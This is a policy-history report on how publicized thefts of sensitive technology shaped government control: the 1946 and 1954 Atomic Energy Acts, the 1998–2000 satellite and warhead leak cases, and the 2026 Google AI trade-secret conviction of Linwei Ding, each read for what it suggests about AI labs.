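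The order of events fits the forecast, but the government already owned the atomic bomb project when the spying became public, so no company lost control of an industry. The scandal led Congress to write stricter secrecy rules into the law and to give the armed forces a larger role in a program it was handing to civilians. A much more damaging theft came to light in 1950, and in 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies.

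### A project that was already nationalized

The Army took charge of the atomic bomb work in June 1942 and ran it as the Manhattan Project, which Aschenbrenner uses as a model for AI. Private companies and universities did much of the work under government contracts. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter on the history of nuclear secrecy, the government controlled everything from uranium mining to finished weapons. It also owned nearly all the country's fissionable material, the enriched uranium and plutonium that bombs need. In *Liminal 1946*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) calls the atomic bomb work "already a de facto nationalized sector".

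When the war ended, Congress had to decide who would run the atomic program in peacetime. War Department lawyers had drafted the May-Johnson bill, named after the two members of Congress who introduced it in October 1945. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, testified that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power, and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant supported him. Many of the project's scientists opposed the bill because of the military's role. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a Department of Energy history, scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge thought it would keep research under military control in peacetime. They particularly disliked its penalties for breaking security rules, which included ten years in prison.

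Their lobbying worked, and by the end of 1945 President Truman had withdrawn his support for the bill. On December 20 Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, introduced a rival bill that put five full-time civilian commissioners in charge and left much more of the science open. A Senate committee was still holding hearings on it when the spy story broke. Hardly anyone proposed giving the program to private owners, and the main dispute by then was whether soldiers or civilians would run it and how much of it would be secret.

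### Gouzenko's defection and Groves's leak

Igor Gouzenko was a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa and a lieutenant in Soviet military intelligence. On September 5, 1945, three days after the end of the war, he defected with 109 documents about Soviet spying in the West, including efforts to steal nuclear secrets. Because the papers came from inside the embassy, they left little doubt about which state was responsible, whereas investigators of a computer break-in rarely get such good evidence.

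*How the Cold War Began ... with British Help* recounts that Canada alerted its allies, and that the FBI and MI5, Britain's domestic security service, each sent agents to interview Gouzenko. The public heard nothing for five months. Some American officials therefore knew about the spying through the autumn of 1945, but support in Congress still moved from the Army's bill to McMahon's more open one.

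In February 1946 Groves leaked the story of the spy ring to the press. According to Wellerstein, the ring didn't worry Groves much, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered important. But the leak came while senators were deciding how much nuclear information to keep secret, and it badly damaged the campaign for openness.

News of the arrests in Canada followed on February 16. Canada had invoked the War Measures Act, an emergency law, to detain suspects indefinitely in peacetime while a royal commission interrogated them, according to historyofrights.ca. The government held about 20 people, and the courts convicted 11. According to Time, the government's first public report accused three Canadians and one British subject of giving secrets to the Soviet Union.

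McMahon called a closed session of his committee to hear Groves, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover and Secretary of State James Byrnes. Groves told the senators that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had passed information about the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents.

### How the bill changed

McMahon's committee finished rewriting the bill in April, about two months after the news broke. The Senate passed it unanimously on June 1. The House passed a harsher version on July 20 by 265 votes to 79. Truman signed the final text on August 1, almost 11 months after Gouzenko defected.

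| Provision | McMahon's bill, December 1945 | The Act, August 1946 | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title of the information section | "Dissemination of Information" | "Control of Information" | Senate committee |
| Nuclear information | Basic science open, related technical information restricted | Nearly everything secret until the government releases it | Senate committee |
| The armed forces | No official position | A liaison committee with a right to be consulted and to appeal to the president | Senate committee |
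| Access to secret data | No required FBI investigation | FBI investigation of everyone with access | House |
| Heaviest penalty for spying | No death penalty | Death or life in prison in some cases | House |

Accounts differ on how open the original bill was. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes a bill that would have restricted technical information, while Wellerstein writes that it had no secrecy provisions. Either way, the bill was much less restrictive than the law that passed.

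The most unusual change in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* was a new legal category called restricted data, which covered all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. The only exception was information that the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it could safely publish.

Information normally becomes secret when an official classifies it, but restricted data is secret as soon as it exists, an idea known as "born classified". The commission could release such information but could not restrict other information, because Congress had already defined what was restricted. Wellerstein explains that the clause was the last of several awkward attempts to let the commission enforce secrecy without letting it decide what was secret. This attempt to limit officials' power produced a stranger and in some ways stricter system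 than the Army's bill, which would have handled nuclear secrets like any other military secrets.

The category also covers information that private citizens work out for themselves. In March 1950 the commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the mid-to-late 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop their private research on gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium, and they did. The government had the final say over what private companies could research, which comes close to a takeover without a change of ownership. But this happened some 20 years after the spy scandal, when businesses wanted to profit from a sensitive technology. A similar law for AI could make a lab's unpublished methods secret as soon as its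 researchers devised them, while the lab stayed private.

The penalties depended on what the offender intended. A court could impose death or life in prison only if the jury recommended it and the offender meant to injure the United States. Someone who meant only to help a foreign country faced up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $20,000. Someone who merely had reason to believe that the information would be used for either purpose faced up to 10 years and a fine of up to $10,000.

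The armed forces gained influence but didn't regain control. The commission had to consult the Military Liaison Committee on the development, manufacture, use and storage of bombs, and on secrecy about weapons. If the committee objected to a decision, it could go to the secretary of war or the secretary of the navy, who could take the matter to the president. An active or retired officer had to head the commission's military division. But the five commissioners, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, managed both military and peaceful work. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry Wellerstein began at The President and the Bomb, concludes that the framework still embodied civilian control despite the late changes.

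The Act also ended most nuclear sharing with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the bomb. It barred exchanging information about industrial uses with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, and its secrecy rules covered weapons. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1943 and 1944 to cooperate, but the Senate had never seen the agreements. In 1952 McMahon told Churchill that if senators had seen the 1943 agreement, there would have been no such Act. It can't have helped that one of the accused spies was British, but McMahon's explanation suggests that the senators' ignorance of the agreement mattered more than fear of spies. The British government felt let down and then built its own bomb.

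The law did take some private property. The commission became the owner of all fissionable material in the country, and nobody else could own a plant capable of making enough of it for a weapon. The law also revoked patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for using it in weapons. Owners were entitled to compensation. Since the Manhattan Project already held almost everything of importance, the law mainly prevented a private industry from starting. The commission could still hire companies to run its plants, subject to frequent inspections and its security rules.

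These ownership rules also did little to prevent the kind of theft Gouzenko had exposed, since a physicist can pass on what he knows whether the government or a company owns the plutonium. The new secrecy rules and background checks targeted spying more directly.

### What the scandal caused

Historians agree that the spy story affected the law. Wellerstein writes that it made McMahon and his allies "change their tune a bit". Benjamin Wilson (2021) goes further in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy, suggesting that restricted data might never have existed if Groves hadn't leaked the story while the committee was working on the bill.

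The timing supports Wilson. The original bill kept basic science open, the spy news broke during the hearings, and the committee's next version had the new category. But the bill had problems before the story broke. In January 1946, a witness told the committee that basic science and practical know-how were almost impossible to separate. If he was right, the original rule wouldn't have worked, and senators would have had to either release more than they wanted or restrict more than the scientists wanted. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* also reports that many in Congress doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 could protect atomic information, and that the spy news reinforced these worries.

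The politics were also moving against openness. The bill's most influential opponents thought it too lax about security, and the April changes satisfied most of them, along with the War Department. The scientists who had defeated May-Johnson were worn out and mainly wanted a law that didn't put the military in charge. Relations with the Soviet Union were also worsening. In the same month as Groves's leak, the diplomat George Kennan sent his "Long Telegram" from Moscow, arguing that the Soviet Union saw itself in permanent conflict with the West.

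Without the scandal, Congress would probably still have created a civilian commission and kept the bomb under government control, because both had strong support before February. It would probably also have passed some secrecy rules. The automatic secrecy of restricted data and the death penalty are the provisions most likely to have been different, though a later Congress might have tightened the law as the Cold War went on. The historian Michael Falcone notes in *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023) that the United States had almost no framework for keeping secrets before the 1940s and improvised the one it got. A well-timed leak could therefore make a large difference.

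The case is weaker evidence for the forecast than it first appears, because Groves already favored tight secrecy and the spy story helped his side in an existing argument. The story could change the law within months because a suitable bill was already before Congress. If a theft from an AI lab became public during a debate over AI legislation, the legislation's supporters and opponents would have a similar opportunity. But taking control of a working private company would go much further than what Congress did in 1946.

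### Why Congress loosened the monopoly after Fuchs

The worst thefts had taken place before McMahon introduced his bill, but Congress didn't know about them. In December 1946, four months after Truman signed the Act, the Army codebreaker Meredith Gardner made a breakthrough in reading wartime Soviet cables. One message from 1944 listed scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. The list suggested a breach that could have been much worse than the Canadian one, but the government kept the discovery extremely secret. The codebreaking project, later called Venona, took years to lead investigators to the spies.

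One of them was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British. He did important theoretical calculations for the first atomic bombs and early hydrogen bomb designs, and gave the Soviet Union information during the war and shortly afterward. Groves thought the Canadian ring had obtained nothing vital, but Fuchs had worked at the center of the project. British police arrested him in February 1950, about six months after the first Soviet atomic test. In March, after a 90-minute trial, a London court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

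American arrests followed, including those of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the government executed in June 1953 for conspiracy to commit espionage. Officials had expected never to declassify implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives. Wellerstein writes that they released the idea in 1951 so that prosecutors could use it as evidence in the Rosenberg case. Any government that wants to prosecute a theft of secrets in open court may similarly have to reveal some of what was stolen.

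The Fuchs case suggests that the seriousness of a theft doesn't determine how tightly a government controls the technology. Congress knew about the case, and in April 1951 the committee that oversaw the nuclear program, chaired by McMahon, published a study called *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1951). Yet that same year Congress relaxed the ban on foreign sharing. The president could now give other countries some information about reactors and the production of fissionable material, if the National Security Council first recommended it in writing and he determined that the transfer wouldn't endanger the country.

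The larger change came with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which President Eisenhower signed on August 30. It allowed private companies to own and operate nuclear reactors under government licenses. Its opening sections list stronger competition in private enterprise among the act's aims and provide for private use of government property under regulation. The government still owned the nuclear fuel, so the companies relied on federal material.

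*Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* gives two main reasons for the change. American companies were interested in nuclear power but couldn't build commercial reactors without information that the government was keeping secret. The government had also spent heavily on nuclear weapons, and a civilian power industry would help justify the cost. According to *Reactor Development*, a government status report from the period, officials redrafted a bill in November 1953 to encourage industrial participation, and by early 1954, 12 groups of manufacturers and utilities were studying reactor technology.

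The other reason was foreign policy. At the United Nations in December 1953, Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a program under which the United States would help friendly countries use nuclear technology peacefully. He also wanted to cooperate more closely with allies on defense. Eisenhower (1954) explained in his *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954* that allies needed information to train in using and defending against atomic weapons, and to judge what an enemy could do. He presented the law as an update after eight years of great progress.

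The 1946 Act assumed that peaceful and military uses of atomic energy couldn't be separated. Physicists repeatedly said so in that year's hearings, since a reactor for power also makes plutonium. To share reactors with other countries, Congress had to abandon this assumption, and the 1954 Act relied on safeguards to keep material from being diverted into weapons. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, this meant implicitly accepting the risk that some countries would use American reactors to make bombs.

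The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the secrecy system but made information easier to release. Restricted data was still secret from the moment it existed, and the definition now expressly included weapon design. Under the 1946 Act, the commission could publish information only if this would not adversely affect national defense and security. The 1954 Act required it to release information that it could publish without "undue risk" and to keep reviewing what was still secret. Suspicion of individual scientists also continued. In 1954 the commission held hearings on J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, and revoked his security clearance.

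The thefts may even have made it easier to loosen the law. By 1954 the Soviet Union had the bomb, so keeping American companies ignorant of reactor technology did less to protect the country than it had in 1946. Eisenhower did not give this as a reason when he signed the new law. But he did want to give allies information for defending themselves against atomic weapons, which had become much more urgent since the first Soviet test.

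There was no private nuclear industry to take over in 1950, so Fuchs's case can't show whether a serious theft would lead the government to take over a private industry. It does show that a serious theft need not keep an industry under government control once businesses and the president want to open it to private companies. The reasons for loosening the monopoly would apply less well to AI. The information Fuchs gave away was several years old when the public learned of the theft, and the Soviet Union had already used it. A lab that lost a frontier model would soon have a better one, which officials would have the same reason to protect.

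The return to private industry was slow. Several accidents at research reactors, including partial meltdowns, made companies wary of building their own. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped their liability for a nuclear accident.

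## Alleged leaks of satellite and warhead technology to China, 1998 to 2000

In 1998 and 1999, after the press reported that China had obtained American secrets, Congress moved the licensing of satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department and put the nuclear weapons laboratories under a new agency. The satellite makers are a closer parallel to AI labs than the early bomb program is, because they were private companies with foreign customers, whereas the government already owned the bomb program when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The satellite makers kept their owners and managers, and private contractors continued to run the weapons laboratories.

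Congress passed both laws within about seven months of the main press reports, while investigators were still arguing about what China had learned and from whom.

| | Satellites | Weapons laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Government learns of the possible loss | May 1996 (Loral) | 1995 |
| Main press reports | April 1998 | March 1999 |
| President signs the law | October 17, 1998 | October 5, 1999 |
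| Time from press reports to law | About 6 months | About 7 months |
| New supervisor takes over | March 15, 1999 | March 1, 2000 |
| Legal cases end | January 2002 (Loral), March 2003 (Hughes) | September 2000 (Wen Ho Lee) |

### What Hughes and Loral told Chinese engineers

In 1988 the Reagan administration decided to let China launch American-built satellites. A Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by Hughes Electronics exploded in January 1995, and another carrying one built by Loral Space and Communications exploded in February 1996. Engineers from the two companies helped review the failures, and the U.S. government later accused both companies of giving China expertise it could use in ballistic missiles. The fullest public chronology is the Congressional Research Service's *China: Possible Missile Technology Transfers*, last updated in 2003.

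Hughes and Chinese rocket engineers investigated the 1995 failure together for about six months. The Defense Department reviewed the documents in 1998 and concluded that Hughes had shown the engineers how to correct oversimplified mathematical models. These models predict the forces on a rocket and its satellite during flight, and the air pressure on the fairing, the nose cone that protects the satellite. Hughes replied that the Commerce Department had approved its report. A single licensing officer at Commerce had approved it, and the department had not consulted the Defense Department or the State Department.

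Loral became involved because insurers insisted on an independent review of China's own investigation of the 1996 crash, according to the Cox Committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC*, a chapter of a later House report. China's state launch company asked Wah Lim, a senior vice president at Loral, to lead the review. He recruited engineers from Loral, Hughes and European companies.

The Chinese investigators blamed a bad solder joint in the unit that senses the rocket's motion. Lim's committee agreed, though it said that only further tests could confirm this. The committee met in California and Beijing, interviewed more than 100 Chinese engineers and technical staff with no US government monitor present, and produced over 200 pages of data and analysis. Its secretary faxed the report to China before Loral had consulted the State Department. Loral informed the government in May 1996 and later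 admitted that "mistakes were made", but denied passing on any significant technology.

The reviews mattered to the military because China's Long March rockets and its long-range missiles shared much of their technology. The CIA compared 11 kinds of technology in space rockets and ballistic missiles. Six were the same in both, four were similar, and only the warhead was unique to missiles. The main concern in a 1998 interagency review was that China had seen how Western engineers diagnose failures, which could make all its rockets more reliable. Like an AI lab's algorithmic secrets, this knowledge could pass in conversation, and its effect was hard to prove later.

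Officials disagreed about the damage. A Pentagon office concluded in May 1997 that the two companies had harmed national security, while CIA analysts at the time saw no proliferation concerns. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said in 1998 that any such transfers had improved Chinese missiles "only incrementally". The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence of American technology in the missiles China had already deployed. It thought that the information could improve China's present and future missiles, but that help from other countries had probably mattered more.

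### How Congress moved satellite licensing

In April 1998 the New York Times reported that the Justice Department was conducting a criminal investigation of both companies. It also reported that Clinton had approved the export of another Loral satellite to China in February, although the Justice Department had warned that this could damage a prosecution. Loral's chairman had been the Democratic Party's largest individual donor in 1996. A Justice Department task force reportedly found no evidence that he had corruptly influenced the decision, but the donations gave Clinton's opponents a second reason to pursue the case.

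On May 20 the House voted 364 to 54 to ban satellite exports to China. The Senate's bill had no such ban, and in September negotiators from the two chambers agreed to move licensing to the State Department instead. On October 17 Clinton signed the defense authorization act for fiscal 1999, which included the licensing change. He said he strongly opposed the change and would try to limit its effects. The chairmen of six congressional committees then warned him not to violate the law.

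Congress largely reversed Clinton's 1996 decision to move the licensing of most satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and satellites again counted as munitions. Under State's plan for the change, the Defense Department could veto an application, but Commerce could only comment on it. The law also required an intelligence review of export applications and a license for every investigation of a failed launch, with exceptions for launches by close allies. Companies had to pay for the Defense Department's monitors.

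Putting State in charge would have helped in the Hughes case, where Commerce had acted alone. It's less clear that this would have stopped Loral, whose committee sent its report without a license from any department. The 1996 transfer to Commerce had also already specified that State would license failure investigations.

By this report's definitions for AI, the law was a stricter export control and fell short of a takeover. The government already had the final say over whether a satellite could go to China, and the law changed which officials made that decision and what they had to consider. Hughes and Loral still decided what to build and whom to hire, though they could lose a customer when the government refused a license. In February 1999, before the change took effect, the administration blocked a $450 million Hughes project because it feared the Chinese military would use the satellite.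 The buyers dropped Hughes two months later.

Congress acted long before the accusations were resolved. The Senate Intelligence Committee published its findings in May 1999, seven months after Clinton signed the law. The Justice Department eventually dropped its criminal investigations of both companies. In January 2002 Loral, without admitting or denying the charges, agreed to a $20 million civil settlement, including a $14 million fine and at least $6 million to improve compliance.

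In December 2002, the State Department charged Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, with 123 violations of export law. The companies settled for $32 million the following March and acknowledged that the offenses were serious. The settlements support Congress's suspicion that the companies had broken the rules, but they don't establish how much China's missiles improved, and no court ever ruled on that question.

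### Satellite sales after the transfer

The Satellite Industry Association, which represents the manufacturers, blamed the State Department's controls for a loss of business to Europe. Of the orders for large communications satellites that went to American or European makers, the American share fell from 76 percent in 1997 to 45 percent in 2000. The association also told two members of Congress that California's satellite industry had lost $1.2 billion in potential revenue and more than 1,000 new jobs because of the controls.

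Weak demand, which others blamed, doesn't explain the drop in American companies' market share, because the drop came before the downturn. Satellite makers around the world struggled after 2000, Boeing reported excess capacity across the industry, and commercial launches fell from 35 in 2000 to 16 in 2001. American companies won 19 orders in 1997 and 13 in 2000, while the market-share percentages imply that European orders rose from 6 to about 16, so the combined market grew over that period.

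That doesn't prove the new controls were responsible. State took over only in March 1999, so some of the decline may have come earlier, and 1997 was the American companies' best year. There were also so few orders that a few buyers' decisions could change the percentages a lot. The association's revenue figure is harder to check because it depends on guesses about sales that never happened.

Supporters of the transfer cited a June 2001 report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, which found that the State and Commerce departments took similar amounts of time to process licenses. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, argued that State's licensing and the Defense Department's monitoring were prudent because satellite technology was sensitive. These are good replies to the complaint that State was slow, but the transfer could still have hurt sales,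 since a foreign buyer could avoid American licensing by ordering from a European company, and satellite makers also wanted more predictable decisions. In April 2002 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another research group, argued that returning communications satellites to Commerce "would go far to repair damage".

Separate sanctions effectively stopped satellite exports to China in September 2001, when the State Department penalized a Chinese company for passing missile technology to Pakistan. China had launched no commercial satellites since 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service. Business lost in China after the sanctions would have been lost whichever department issued licenses.

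Congress had imposed the stricter rules in six months, but it took 14 years to relax them. In 2001 a House committee approved returning most satellites to Commerce's control, but the Armed Services Committee removed the provision and the House never voted on the bill. Congress partly reversed the transfer in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2013, which President Obama signed in January 2013. The act let the president move satellites back to Commerce but still barred exporting them to China or launching them there.

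### The warhead document and the Cox and Rudman reports

The satellite affair led directly to the second case. In June 1998 the House created a committee under Representative Christopher Cox to investigate the launches, and that October the inquiry widened to include possible spying at the weapons laboratories, according to *The Cox Committee Report*, an assessment by scholars at Stanford University.

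The main evidence was a secret Chinese document, dated 1988, that contained design information about the W88, the most advanced small American warhead. Someone offered it to the CIA in 1995, and the CIA later decided that Chinese intelligence had sent this person. Nobody knew why China would reveal that it had this information. It might have wanted to make its nuclear forces look stronger or to start a disruptive spy hunt in the United States, or it might have made a mistake. The FBI opened an investigation in September 1995 and focused on Los Alamos.

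The Congressional Research Service's *China: Suspected Acquisition of U.S. Nuclear Weapon Secrets* dates the first press reports to January 1999. The scandal grew in early March, when the New York Times and other newspapers reported on suspected spying at Los Alamos. On March 8, the laboratory fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist who worked on the computer codes that simulate nuclear explosions.

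In April the intelligence agencies concluded that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying and that this had probably sped up its work on future weapons. They didn't know whether China had any blueprints. China had also learned from published information and its own research. It had not visibly modernized its deployed nuclear force.

The declassified version of the Cox Committee's *U.S. National Security and Military/Commercial Concerns with the People's Republic of China*, published on May 25, 1999, gave a more alarming account. It reported that China had stolen information on seven American warheads and now had design information "on a par with our own". The physicist W. K. H. Panofsky, one of the Stanford scholars, called the report's claims of theft largely unsupported. He argued that nobody could tell how much of a future Chinese warhead would come from spying and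 how much from public information or Chinese engineers. Nicholas Rostow, a former lawyer for the committee, replied that almost all the report's important findings rested on classified evidence. If he was right, outsiders could not check the most important claims in a debate that soon led to a law.

Clinton had asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, headed by former senator Warren Rudman, for a separate review. The board reported on June 15 and rejected the extreme views on both sides. It thought the evidence on most suspected leaks supported "plausible inferences -- but not irrefutable proof" of who had spied and how. The board had no mandate to decide whether particular acts of espionage had occurred.

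The board was much more certain about the Energy Department, which was responsible for the laboratories. It called the department a "dysfunctional bureaucracy" that could not reform itself, and complained that officials had disputed and delayed a presidential order on security. It recommended a new nuclear agency, either largely self-governing within the department or independent of it, and warned against ever putting the laboratories under the Defense Department.

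### A new agency for the same laboratories

Three Republican senators had drafted a similar plan in May, but Senate leaders dropped it after Energy Secretary Bill Richardson threatened to recommend a veto. Rudman's report changed the debate, according to the American Institute of Physics. On July 7 Richardson accepted a new agency as long as it stayed under his control, and two weeks later the Senate approved one by 96 votes to 1.

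House and Senate negotiators then wrote a stronger version into the defense authorization act for fiscal 2000. Clinton signed it on October 5, 1999, creating the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) inside the Energy Department. Its head answers to the energy secretary, who can delegate this authority only to the deputy secretary, according to the law's text, published by the Department of Energy (2024). Other department officials were not supposed to direct the agency's staff.

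Clinton tried to weaken this separation from the start. When he signed the law, he told Richardson to run the new agency himself until further notice. Richardson's plan for setting it up gave some officials jobs in both the department and the agency. A special panel of the House Armed Services Committee reviewed the plan and concluded in *Department of Energy National Nuclear Security Administration Implementation Plan* (2000) that it would violate key provisions of the law. The agency opened on March 1, 2000, and its first permanent head, General John Gordon, took office in late June.

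The reorganization barely changed who ran the laboratories. The government owned the sites, but the University of California ran Los Alamos and Livermore, and Lockheed Martin ran Sandia. More than 80 percent of the Energy Department's workforce worked for contractors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy* (1999). Richardson assigned about 2,000 federal employees to the new agency. Some people argued that the university supervised the laboratories poorly. Congress could have changed the university's contract, but the reorganization left it in place.

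Congress had again acted while the facts were unsettled. A bipartisan Senate report in August 1999 took no position on whether China had obtained the W88 design. In September, two weeks before Clinton signed the law, the Justice Department and the FBI announced that they would look beyond Los Alamos, including at military sites and defense contractors. By November the FBI had reportedly traced errors in the Chinese document to an organization that assembled the warheads, which was evidence that the leak came from there. The possible sources included Sandia, Lockheed Martin and the Navy. In 2000 the investigation moved further toward the Pentagon and its contractors, which the new agency didn't supervise.

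Rudman's board had a good defense against the charge of haste. Its case for reorganization relied on 20 years of poor security at the Energy Department, which would have justified a change even if the W88 secrets had leaked from somewhere else. GAO also criticized the department's unclear lines of authority and predicted that piecemeal reforms would fail. A suspected leak can therefore prompt Congress to fix a problem that had little to do with the leak. Similarly, officials might not need to prove that an AI model was stolen before replacing a lab's regulator, especially if earlier reviews had found the lab's security weak.

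### The collapse of the case against Wen Ho Lee

Before Los Alamos fired Lee, FBI investigators had doubted that he was the spy. He had passed a lie detector test in December 1998, and in January 1999 the FBI's Albuquerque office questioned whether he was the main suspect. A later Justice Department review found that the FBI had spent "years investigating the wrong crime".

The FBI did find that Lee had copied large files of weapons codes from a secure computer system to an open one and onto tapes. He said he wanted backup copies, and that the laboratory had not classified the files when he copied them. Prosecutors had him arrested on December 10, 1999, on 59 charges of mishandling nuclear weapons information. They did not charge him with passing it to China, but 39 of the charges fell under the Atomic Energy Act and carried a possible life sentence.

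Lee spent nine months in jail awaiting trial, much of it in solitary confinement. On September 13, 2000, he pleaded guilty to one charge of keeping national defense information without permission, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. Judge James Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served.

Parker apologized to Lee for the way the government had held him. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000), he blamed top officials in Washington and the local prosecutor's office in December 1999, and said they had "embarrassed our entire nation". He had kept Lee in jail because prosecutors persuaded him that releasing Lee would endanger the country, and he could not understand why they now agreed to free Lee without restrictions. But he also told Lee that he had committed a serious crime, that a jury might have convicted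 him, and that 278 days in jail was not an unjust punishment.

Salon's *No apologies* (2000) reported that Clinton called the affair "quite troubling". According to Democracy Now!, Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI director Louis Freeh told senators that they would probably have won at trial but had settled because of national security concerns. Parker noted that the deal came shortly before the government had to give him a large amount of information for private review. The deadline fits Reno's explanation, but also the suspicion that officials wanted to hide weaknesses in their case.

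The new agency remained in place after the prosecution of Lee failed. By then it had its own director and staff, and its supporters could still cite Rudman's findings about the Energy Department. If Congress had waited for the Lee case to end before debating the reorganization, it would have known much more about the investigation but faced less public pressure to act.

### Security and science at the laboratories

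Critics feared that the new security rules would damage research. In April 1999 Richardson temporarily stopped scientific work on the computers that held nuclear weapons secrets. The October law barred visitors from listed sensitive countries until senior officials had certified the laboratories' precautions, although Richardson could grant exceptions. He also considered lie detector tests for more than 5,000 employees, then reduced the number to about 800.

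By early 2000 some people worried that the tense atmosphere was hurting the laboratories' scientific mission. The investigation of Lee also led to complaints of racial profiling, and both chambers of Congress passed resolutions about prejudice and discrimination against people of Asian descent. These complaints describe a real risk for laboratories that depended on attracting scientists, but they do not measure lost research the way the satellite industry counted lost orders.

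Rudman's board replied that science and security could coexist. It cited NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as organizations with their own management, strong research and respectable security records. It also defended the foreign visitors program as valuable to American science. Richardson began granting exceptions to the visitor ban in December 1999, saying he wanted to restore the balance between security and science.

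The security improvements were also hard to judge. In January 2000 the Energy Department's security chief said that it was now very hard for employees to move nuclear secrets to unclassified computers. That June, the public learned that two hard drives containing nuclear secrets had gone missing at Los Alamos, though they turned up later that month. Rudman said the department had done little to follow his board's advice, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000). In April 2001, GAO's *Views on the Progress of the National Nuclear Security Administration* (2001) reported that the agency was improving its organization, planning and budgeting. But the law had also led to separate counterintelligence offices for the agency and the rest of the department, which critics quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Reform at the Department of Energy* considered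 inefficient and ultimately ineffective.

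## The Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets for the benefit of the Chinese government. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding meant to help China's government when he copied the files. The convictions for ordinary theft of trade secrets still stand, and by October both sides were appealing.

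Ding took documents about chips, networking and data-center software, but no model weights. The government prosecuted him and later sanctioned his Chinese company and its backers. Neither step gave the government any control over Google.

### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centers, so he had permission to read much of what he later took. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 21, 2022 and May 2, 2023. The charges cover a slightly shorter period that ends on April 17, 2023.

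Google logged employees' file transfers and monitored them for suspicious activity. Ding copied the contents of internal documents into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. According to the indictment, this helped him avoid immediate detection, presumably because the new files didn't look like the originals.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) mentioned more than 500 files. The government later put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Prosecutors described only 105 of these documents as trade secrets, and the Justice Department's figure of more than 2,000 stolen pages probably covers just those.

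The 2025 indictment sorts the secrets into seven categories. Three concern Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), its own AI chips: how their main components work, how Google builds them into larger machines, and the software that manages them. Two cover the machines and software that Google built around graphics processing units (GPUs), AI chips it buys from another company. The last two cover the hardware and software of a custom network card that moves data quickly between computers.

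Nobody could run Gemini, Google's main AI model, with these files. They are closer to algorithmic secrets, though they describe the computers that train models more than the training methods. Prosecutors said the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, but he would still have needed the chips. The GPU and networking documents were probably the most useful to a Chinese startup, because it could apply some of the ideas to chips it could buy. Copying a TPU would also require a manufacturer able to produce it.

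### His two Chinese companies

In June 2022, less than a month after the uploads began, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Beijing technology company, emailed Ding about a job as its chief technology officer. The offer was 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and stock. Rongshu wanted to develop software that made AI run faster on GPUs, which was close to Ding's work at Google. He spent October 2022 to March 2023 in China and met investors on Rongshu's behalf without telling Google.

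By May 2023 he had founded a second company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and was running it while still employed by Google. Zhisuan proposed to build a system that distributes work among thousands of AI chips. MiraclePlus, a Chinese program that trains and funds startups, accepted the company, and an affiliate of the program invested in exchange for 7 percent of it.

Ding pitched Zhisuan in Beijing on November 24, 2023, at an event that The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026) calls the highlight of the MiraclePlus program. He told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputing technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Days later, he circulated a company document that said of Google's system, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

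### How Google found out

Google first caught Ding over a different set of files, which he uploaded to another personal account on December 2, 2023, while in China. He told an investigator on December 8 that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave Google. He also signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier files or his two companies.

Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7. In December he also downloaded the stolen secrets from his cloud account to his own computer, and he resigned on the 26th.

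On December 29 Google learned about the pitch in Beijing. It cut off Ding's network access, searched his past activity and found the uploads, the first of which was 19 months old. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days in December when Ding was in China. Bloomberg Government identifies the colleague as a former intern of Ding's.

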